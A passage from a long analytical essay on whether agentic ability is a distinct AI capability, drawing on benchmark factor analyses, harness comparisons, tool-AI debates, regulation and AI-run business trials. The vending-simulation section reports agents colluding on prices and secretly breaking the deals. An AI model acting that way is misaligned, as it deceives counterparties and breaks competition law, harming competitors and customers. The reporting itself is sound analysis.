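The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. A colleague of the analyst looked at the list and said "it's Claude". Before that, the component had seemed to reflect being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics.

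These data can't show whether the pattern reflects a separate agentic ability or one company's priorities, because Anthropic was deliberately training its models for agentic coding. The pattern is also incomplete, because SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software, contributed to the general component but isn't among the tests with the largest weights on the second. The ADeLe Team add that most of the benchmarks tested reasoning and mathematics, so few agentic tests were available to form a component.

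Epoch AI later used rank correlations to measure how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so rankings were almost as similar across subjects as within them. But the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no separate category for agentic tests, so the comparison doesn't show whether agentic tests correlate more strongly with one another than with exams.

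### How progress over time creates correlation

Epoch also warns that correlations look higher when a benchmark covers models from many years. One of its benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Claude Opus 4.5 would beat GPT-2 XL on almost any test, so including models this far apart raises the correlation even between tests that measure unrelated things.

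Suppose that a company releases one model at each of four times, and that ability A is acting and ability B is answering questions.

| Time | A | B | A minus its trend | B minus its trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The correlation of 0.67 between the two abilities comes from their shared upward trend, so it doesn't show that they have a common cause. Both rise by an average of one point per release, and the best straight line through each is 1, 2, 3, 4. Once that trend is subtracted, the correlation is −1, because every model that is above the trend at acting is below it at answering by the same amount.

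The adjusted figure isn't necessarily the true one. If a single underlying ability had improved steadily and raised both scores, subtracting the trend would have removed the effect the researcher was looking for. The unadjusted figure describes models from different years, while the adjusted one is more relevant to a buyer choosing between models released at about the same time.

Two studies have made adjustments of this kind. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size from scores on 19 language and reasoning tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounted for some, but not most, of the agreement between tasks. A standard factor analysis of the original scores gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns's preferred model,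 which explicitly includes size, has two large factors, with 41% and 36%. The split does not seem to come from the treatment of size, because a version that left size out and only rescaled the scores gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models with scores on five tests. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, or 77% after adjusting for release date. In people, the usual figure is 40–60%. Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On a set of four tests, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. The later group contains only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change.

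Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations between the five tests turned negative after he removed the general component, averaging −0.24. Much of this would happen whether or not the models specialise. When five tests contribute about equally to a component, the remainders of a model's five scores after removing it must add up to roughly zero, so a model with a positive remainder on one test must have a negative remainder on at least one other. If the remainders vary by similar amounts on each test, their average correlation has to be about −0.25.

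These two analyses show that a general factor remains after adjustment for size or date. They could not have detected an agentic factor, because none of their tests requires a model to act over many steps.

### Zhu's two tests

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) included agentic tests and checked directly whether they measured a separate ability. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

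Zhu calls four of the benchmarks economic: OpenAI's GDPval, which tests professional work; Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which agents use tools to serve simulated customers. The other eight mostly cover science, knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds 59 minutes before capturing the data, according to Zhu's own file records, and deposited the plan publicly later. The second hypothesis had two parts.

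| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| 2a. That factor tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Yes |
| 2b. Adjusting for date weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| 3. Economic tests form their own factor after the adjustment | All four load mainly on a factor that parallel analysis keeps | Parallel analysis keeps only one factor | No |
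| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Clear overall gain, and gains on most of the four tests | Clear overall gain, and clear gains on three tests | Yes, with linear models |

The near miss on 2b's 15-point threshold means little. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, and the fall was 24.1 points when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. Zhu also admits that the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns, in which adjusting for size cut the dominant factor from 72% to 41%.

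The third and fourth results matter most for agents, and they seem to conflict. The third concerns the structure of the scores. Twelve standardised tests have twelve units of variance in total. In the unadjusted scores, the first component accounted for 9.53 units and the second for 0.91. The second component failed parallel analysis because random data of the same size can produce a second component of up to about 1.57. But the first component left only 2.47 units for all the others, and a second component would have needed nearly two-thirds of that to pass. Parallel analysis therefore had little chance of detecting a modest agentic factor.

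Zhu also tried extracting three factors, although the rule didn't justify it. All four economic tests then loaded mainly on the same factor, at between 0.50 and 1.01. So did a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Zhu's original plan had counted as economic. However, a test of factual knowledge that penalises invented answers loaded on this factor at 0.69, higher than two of the four economic tests, so the factor doesn't measure only the ability to act.

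Fourth, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted each configuration's score on it from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

This advantage appeared only with linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Tree models sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a factor score is above a certain value. In tree models, the three factors predicted worse than the average did, raising the squared error by 0.18 or 0.23 depending on the type of tree. Tree models usually need more data to trace a smooth relationship, and here they fitted worse than linear models even with one input. The reversal may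 therefore reflect the difficulty of fitting flexible models to 96 cases more than it reflects AI abilities. Still, an advantage this small is weak evidence if it depends on the choice of model.

Both results can hold because the two tests have different thresholds. Several factors can improve a forecast slightly without any of them being large enough for parallel analysis to keep. For example, overall body size accounts for most of the differences between people in arm length, leg length and waist, but a tailor who knows a customer's size can still predict sleeve length a little better by also measuring the legs. The extra measurement is useful even if the pattern behind it is too weak to pass a test for a second dimension.

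The better forecasts don't show that agentic ability is separate, because the average gain was larger on the other eight benchmarks (0.048) than on the four economic tests. When Zhu predicted one economic test, the inputs still included the other three. Hiding all four at once would show whether exams and coding tests alone contain enough information to predict the economic results, but Zhu acknowledges not having done this.

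### The number of factors depends on the method

Other researchers have found more factors by using different tests and looser rules for how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, ethical judgement and graduate-level reasoning, in the scores of 60 models on 44 language tasks. They chose the number partly by requiring the factors to explain 85% of the variance. None of the eight concerns agency, but the study could not have found such a factor because its tasks were things like summarising and answering questions.

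A September 2026 extension of Epoch's index did produce an agentic axis. It scores each model on four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. The benchmarks that best define the agentic axis include the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. The four axes predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did.

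This is suggestive, but the axes depended heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without further constraints, repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new model in a series tends to improve on the last. The index also includes people, who find many abstract puzzles easy and scientific exams hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Including people therefore makes a single scale fit worse, so some of the improvement probably reflects differences between people and machines rather than among machines.

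### Predicting agents from ordinary tests

A more practical way to look for a separate ability is to predict agentic scores from non-agentic tests. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) chose about 100 questions from 19 inexpensive benchmarks to predict 14 models' scores on four agentic ones. They left out one model at a time and predicted its scores from the others. The predictions were off by less than four percentage points on average and ranked pairs of models correctly about 85% of the time.

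This is good evidence that ordinary tests contain most of the information needed to rank agents, but weaker evidence that agentic ability is not separate. Song and colleagues picked their questions from a pool of almost 60,000 because the answers tracked agentic scores. The pool included tests of tool calling, planning and debugging, so some of the questions may measure small parts of agentic ability. Three of the four agentic benchmarks also involve software engineering, where ordinary coding questions should be especially informative.

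Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, looked at what agents do at each stage of a task. They gave each of 15 models seven scores from ordinary benchmarks and seven from transcripts of the model handling simulated banking customers. The transcript scores cover skills such as planning, choosing the next action and recovering from errors. They predicted each family's agentic scores using only models from other families, to avoid comparing closely related models.

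The ordinary scores helped predict all seven agentic skills, but some models consistently did better or worse than predicted. Claude models tended to do better, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Using knowledge | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Reasoning | 66.2 | 70.6 |
| Keeping to a required format | 68.2 | 77.1 |
| Planning as an agent | 81.6 | 70.4 |
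| Choosing actions | 58.4 | 39.7 |
| Recovering from errors | 58.3 | 40.7 |
| Knowing when to stop | 48.2 | 31.8 |

Gemini was ahead on all seven ordinary measures, including four not shown here, and behind on all seven agentic ones. Barring measurement error, a single scale of ability cannot produce this result. We would expect it if agentic ability were partly separate.

The tasks all came from one banking simulation, so Gemini might just have been bad at that kind of customer service. Two other results make this less likely. Zhu found that a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell well short of its predicted score on GDPval, which tests quite different work. And Epoch's Claude component came from older models and other agentic tests. Models from different companies seem to differ in how well they apply their general ability to agentic tasks, for reasons the statistics don't show, though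 they differ much more in general ability itself.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch describes two worlds that could produce a dominant general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

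AI abilities have sometimes been narrow and sometimes general. AlphaGo's skill at Go didn't carry over to anything else, while early large language models overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether people have a single general ability. Krakauer describes how Spearman's critics showed that a general factor can appear in test scores without a single ability behind it, if the tests draw on overlapping sets of many smaller abilities.

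Whether capable agents could be a separate stage depends on which explanation is correct. In a deep world, agents would improve along with AI's other abilities, so a company couldn't develop them early without also advancing AI in general. In a contingent world, a company could produce very capable agents early by paying for the right training, or it could delay them. Artificial capable intelligence might then arrive well before or well after strong performance on exams.

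Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability governed everything. But the benefits of training on that data may still spread widely.

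Epoch suggests separating the two by finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on and checking whether it correlates with the general component. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, came close to running this test. They found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models a visual reasoning test designed for people, and the scores barely correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09). With only ten models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The test also depends on seeing patterns in images, so it is weak evidence of how well models act.

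A training experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could start with several copies of one model and give some of them extra training on software agent tasks, some extra training on mathematics, and the rest the same amount of further training on general text. All the copies would then take the same tests in the same harness, including agent tasks that resemble nothing in the extra training, such as planning a trip or handling an insurance claim. For the copies trained on software agent tasks, the possible results would mean different things:

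| If the extra training improves | Software agent tasks | Unfamiliar agent tasks | Exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deep ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate agentic ability | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Many separate skills | Yes | Little | Little |

The middle row falls between Epoch's two worlds and would best justify treating agentic ability as a category. But if the copies trained on mathematics improved as much on unfamiliar agent tasks as the copies trained to act, the first row would be the better explanation, even if exam scores had hardly changed because they were already near the maximum.

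Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with models of different sizes, since larger models may transfer more of what they learn from one task to another. Leaderboards can't replace this experiment because the companies listed change their data, model size and training methods all at once.

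## Does the ability to act belong to the model or to its setup?

Every score on an agentic test measures a model and a harness together. If "agentic" names a use of AI rather than a kind of AI, much of the score should depend on the harness. Researchers can test this by changing the harness while keeping the model fixed, and the reverse.

### One model in different harnesses

The best-known case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

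Those two scores come from different reasoning effort settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. Comparing scores within a row of the full results does, because the model, games and effort setting are the same across each row.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
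| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness added about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so no single figure describes its effect. Effort made a large difference in the standard harness and almost none in the adapter, where scores were so close to 100% that they had little room to differ.

Astra worked as an agent in both harnesses, choosing moves and seeing their results, and the main difference between the two was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the memory problem in July, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping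 the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but Chollet accepted this kind of change. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark and allows general-purpose settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the standard harness, which is better for comparing models, and the adapter, which is closer to what a customer would get.

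The model matters at least as much as its setup. With the same standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which changes both the model and the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games inside Nvidia's agent system, AVO, while ARC Prize had reported about 30% for the model. Nvidia warns that the reasoning settings and evaluation setup also differed, so the gap doesn't measure what AVO contributed.

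Researchers had noticed the effect of harnesses well before this. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 software repairs. It completed 11.0% of them with an ordinary Linux command line and 18.0% with an interface designed for language models, which showed files 100 lines at a time, kept search results short and rejected edits that contained syntax errors. Both versions included a worked demonstration. Adding a tool could also lower the score. With a search tool that displayed matches one by one, the agent tended to go through all of them and completed 12.0% of the repairs, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool.

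Later comparisons often showed gaps of similar size. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across harnesses.

Many such figures come from single runs, however, and the same model in the same harness gets somewhat different results each time. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore ran seven models in three commonly used coding harnesses and repeated some runs with nothing changed. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness led consistently, but the choice of harness mattered more with some models. OpenCode trailed the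 others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another. The differences between models were far larger. In the Claude Code harness, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks and the weakest model passed 10 or 11.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) also found no clear average advantage to running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their own companies' harnesses instead of a neutral one. The samples were small, and the data for Opus are compatible with anything from a 10-point loss to a 7.5-point gain.

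These results fit Astra's large gap if harnesses matter most when they control what a model can remember. The three coding harnesses all keep or summarise the agent's history, whereas the standard ARC harness removes much of it. Two other results support this explanation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis in which the model had a tight limit on the text it could process. Changing only how the harness managed that text raised the number of completed repairs from 43 to 72 out of 169. *MedicalHarness* (2026) tested 25 pairs of model and harness on medical tasks and found that the choice of model explained the largest share of the variation. Harnesses accounted for 0.18 times as much variation as models on tool-use tasks, but 0.64 times as much on memory tasks.

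### What training puts into the weights

One of Liu and Han's harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, the command line. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo did much worse with a bare command line than with specially designed commands. By 2026, models in mini-SWE-agent were doing about as well as the same models in elaborate commercial products. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the tasks and prompts had changed too, but we would expect this result if developers had moved skills from the harness into the model.

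*Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes a shift in how developers build agents. In early agents, hand-written software controlled when the model planned, called a tool or consulted its memory. Developers now train models to do these things as part of their ordinary behaviour.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning on software repairs lasting up to 100 turns. They rewarded the model only when it submitted a valid repair that passed the tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 65.0%. The model used the same two-tool harness, with the same limits, before and after training, so the improvement must lie in the weights.

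Liu and colleagues also found that a harness can undermine training by compensating for the model's mistakes. Harnesses often correct a badly formed tool call or let the model try again. If the attempt then succeeds, the reward reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the attempt. Liu and colleagues therefore gave no reward to any attempt that contained an invalid call, even one the harness could have repaired.

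A better score on software repair could reflect better programming rather than better use of tools. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, tried to separate the two. They call the knowledge and reasoning needed for a task "task competence", and the ability to carry out a solution through a particular harness "interface competence". To teach only the second, they wrote instructions that spelled out every operation, leaving the model to execute them. Qwen3-4B then took a test of tool use over several turns:

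| Training | Score in the target harness |
|---|---|
| Solved tasks from other harnesses | 8.5% |
| Practice in the target harness, with solutions supplied | 32.5% |
| Both | 58.8% |

The model learned something from the solved tasks but could use little of it until it had practised with the harness. Teaching a model to imitate successful runs in one harness could also reduce its score in another to nearly zero, although reinforcement learning did not cause such drops. The ability to act is therefore partly in the weights, but some of it may be tied to a particular setup. Lee and colleagues tested only small models, and larger ones trained in many harnesses are probably less sensitive to a change of harness.

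This also affects how to interpret Astra's two scores. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained. If that applies to Astra, the standard harness removed reasoning that the model had learned to rely on, and the adapter restored it. A model's weights do nothing until someone runs them, but a developer who has trained them on long tasks has already done much of the work of building an agent.

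### Whether intelligence can do without agency

If developers have to train models to act, they could choose not to. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky suggested building "tool AI", which would work like a map program that displays the best route and leaves the driving to a person. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler similarly proposed that people could get superintelligent abilities from a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job such as translating a text or designing a component. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could become general and keep improving without any single agent that had long-term goals of its own.

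Drexler shows that a society could have very general AI without one general agent, but his argument is weaker as a forecast. Someone has to choose the services and combine their results, and a language model in a loop can do that with few resources. The agent that booked a courier did little more than this. Developers have also found it worthwhile to train one model for many jobs, which makes the services less separate than Drexler imagined.

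In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more specific proposal, which they called "Scientist AI". It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Its answers would be probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Developers would train it to explain the world, not to please people or achieve goals in it. It could help with research and act as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

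The difficulty is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Suppose that a Scientist AI can estimate how likely a parcel is to arrive on time if a given courier carries it. A short program could then repeat one calculation,

a* = argmax_a P(goal | a, history),

which means choosing the action *a* that makes the goal most probable. The program would carry out the action, add the result to the history and ask again. Someone would still have to supply a list of possible actions, but the predictor could help with that too.

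This doesn't defeat Bengio and colleagues' proposal, because they are mainly worried about systems that acquire dangerous goals during training. A predictor inside the loop above pursues a goal that a person typed in, and stops when the person stops the program. But because a predictor can be put in such a loop, a non-agentic design protects against misuse only while the model's owner controls who can query it and how.

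Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, separates autonomy, generality and intelligence in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in one narrow area but has no autonomy, while a self-driving car has autonomy but does only one kind of job. Aguirre thinks people can get most of the benefits of AI from systems that are strong in one or two of these properties, and that the danger comes from combining high levels of all three.

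Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* defines "Tool AI" by human control and includes narrow, controllable agents among its examples, so a tool may also be an agent. This makes the proposal more practical than a ban on systems that act. The essay is less consistent about AGI. Its main definition requires expert performance at essentially all cognitive tasks and the ability to learn new ones, while its table also requires the system to work autonomously. An AI that only answered questions might meet the main definition but not the table's.

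The approval step in the courier example supports Aguirre's claim that autonomy is a separate property. But it also shows that autonomy may be easy to add. If a model is already general and intelligent, and its developer has trained it on long tasks, a customer could make it autonomous by changing a setting.

The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that this separation wouldn't last. One reason is that a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a competitor who lets the system act will be faster and cheaper. The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to think.

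The economic prediction has largely come true, since the leading AI companies now sell agents. But other considerations can outweigh the economic incentive. A bank may keep an approval step because one bad payment costs more than a year of delays, and legislators can make such steps compulsory. The second argument also has some support, because looking things up reduced invented facts in the ReAct experiments. But most of the actions that help a system think, such as reading a document or running a calculation, don't require the power to spend money or delete files. Gwern's argument therefore suggests that a purely passive AI would be uncompetitive, but it gives less reason to think that a capable AI must have wide powers over the outside world.

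A mathematical proof ties agency more closely to intelligence. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, under certain assumptions, any agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof recovers this model from the agent's choices. In a simplified version, an examiner offers an agent two goals: having a courier arrive on time at most *r* times in 100 deliveries, or more than *r* times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If it switches goals when *r* is near 80, its choices imply that the courier is on time about 80% of the time. Repeating this for other actions and situations gives a full set of predictions, which become more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent makes fewer mistakes. The result doesn't hold for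 agents that consider only the next step.

The theorem shows that a general agent must be able to predict, but not the converse. Some people take it as evidence that intelligence and agency are inseparable, which would also require showing that a good predictor must be an agent. Scientist AI assumes only that a good predictor need not be an agent, so the theorem doesn't refute it. The theorem does count against the idea that a clever harness could turn a model with little understanding into a general agent.

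The theorem also doesn't show where the world model is, because it concerns the behaviour of the whole system. ARC Prize observed that Astra, in an experimental harness that let it run code, wrote a program to predict the movements of patrols in a maze game. Part of that system's world model was in a file outside the weights.

### Models and systems in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for models and systems. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the Act's recitals, a model only becomes part of a system when other components, such as a user interface, are added. Developers must document their general-purpose models. They must also evaluate any that pose "systemic risk", reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations.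 Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, such as selecting job applicants, and the rules for high-risk systems include human oversight. If a chatbot and a recruitment agent were built on the same model, the model rules would therefore be the same for both, but only the recruitment agent would fall under the high-risk rules.

The Act has no legal category for agents. It defines AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", which treats autonomy as a property of the system. But an annex allows regulators to consider a model's own autonomy and its access to tools when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. Attributing autonomy to both the system and the model is sensible, since training and setup both contribute to what an agent can do.

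Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, starts from the deployed agent. It is voluntary guidance that advises organisations using agents to assess and limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Limiting an agent's access to tools and data is one of the main ways to reduce risk. An organisation can do this without knowing how the developer trained the model, but these limits don't protect the public from someone who runs the same model without them.

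Where a legal category of "agent" belongs depends on which account of agency is right.

| View | What the category should attach to |
|---|---|
| "Agentic" describes a use | The deployed system, including its tools, permissions and approval steps |
| The ability to act is mostly in the weights | The model, tested in the strongest harness available |
| The ability depends on how well the two fit | Each combination of model and harness, with new tests when either changes |
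| Intelligence and agency can stay apart (Drexler, Bengio) | The system, with lighter rules for a predictor if its owner prevents others from putting it in a loop |
| The danger is a combination of properties (Aguirre) | The system, with limits on the model once autonomy is the only property missing |
| Tools will become agents (Gwern) | The model, before anyone has turned it into an agent |

The word "agent" fits the deployed system best, because only the system has permissions that somebody can inspect or withdraw. Tests of what a model *could* do as an agent should apply to the model, but their results depend heavily on the harness. A regulator who had tested Astra only in the standard harness would have badly underestimated how well it could play the games. Testing the model is especially important when a company releases its weights publicly, because other people will then choose the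 harness and grant permissions that the company can't withdraw.

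## How agents have done when given money, businesses and long tasks

If artificial capable intelligence is a middle stage, AI should become competent at practical projects before it becomes fully general. Researchers have had agents run shops and simulated businesses and work on long software tasks, and the results can partly test this prediction.

No system is recorded as passing the Modern Turing Test, which requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Suleyman still called ACI the next big milestone he was watching for, and asked whether an agent could make the money "legally". Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, which draws on a conversation with Suleyman, says the test is "already being passed", but no documented business supports this. The closest experiments involve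 much smaller sums.

### Real shops

The best-documented of these trials took place in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which tests AI for safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for about a month. The shop consisted of a mini-fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to find suppliers, set prices, manage stock and deal with customers.

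Claudius lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) concludes that Claudius could handle the separate parts of the job, but that its mistakes and exploitable discounts compounded.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and gave Claudius access to web search, customer records and stock information. It also added two agents, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker called Clothius, according to Allmind's summary of *Project Vend*. Anthropic set up machines in New York and London and a second one in San Francisco. It reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on.

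The business was still small. According to Allmind's summary, it had reached $2,649.20 of its $15,000 third-quarter target, or about 18%. The Decoder reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained significant obstacles. IntuitionLabs points out that Anthropic changed the model, instructions, tools and roles together, so nobody can tell which change made the shop profitable.

The customers worked at an AI company, so they were probably more likely than most people to try tricking a shopkeeper built on their own product, which made the job harder. But they also gave the shop a captive market, which most new businesses don't have.

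Anthropic's third experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), tested bargaining by having Claude agents trade real goods on behalf of employees. One employee allowed their agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Suleyman's test also involves negotiation, but these agents didn't have to choose a product, hold stock or keep a company solvent.

Andon Labs has also tried physical retail. Distill Intelligence, which aggregates news about companies, reports that an agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars) in sales and accepted a loss on one event for exposure. The sales figure doesn't show whether Mona made a profit.

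### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 has an agent manage a vending machine for a simulated year, which lets researchers repeat runs under the same conditions, as they can't with a real shop. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. It searches the internet for suppliers and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, and sales vary with price, weather, season and day of the week. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The harness trims the message history as it grows, so the agent has to use tools to keep notes and set reminders.

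The score is the agent's money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the top models earn only a small fraction of this.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines on the same simulated street and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That balance isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, because rivals took some of the customers.

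If Opus 5 began with the usual $500, it multiplied its money about 22 times, more than the tenfold increase Suleyman asks for. But a small sum is much easier to multiply. The number of people who walk past a vending machine limits its sales, so an agent with $100,000 to invest couldn't get the same return from one machine and would have to build a much larger business.

Opus 5 also won by methods that would cause trouble for a real business. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 went further, making price-fixing agreements while secretly charging less, and broke 11 agreements in total, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Price-fixing agreements between competitors are illegal in the United States, so a business run this way could reach $1 million and still fail a test that requires legal profits. Doing well at freelance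 projects evidently didn't guarantee success at running a business either. Claude Fable 5 has the highest reported score on the Remote Labor Index, but it underperformed despite forming price-fixing cartels in most of its runs, according to Distill Intelligence.

### METR's time horizon

The evaluation nonprofit METR tests whether agents can finish long tasks that don't require them to earn money. It introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

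The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for eight hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task must be a single, connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

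| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

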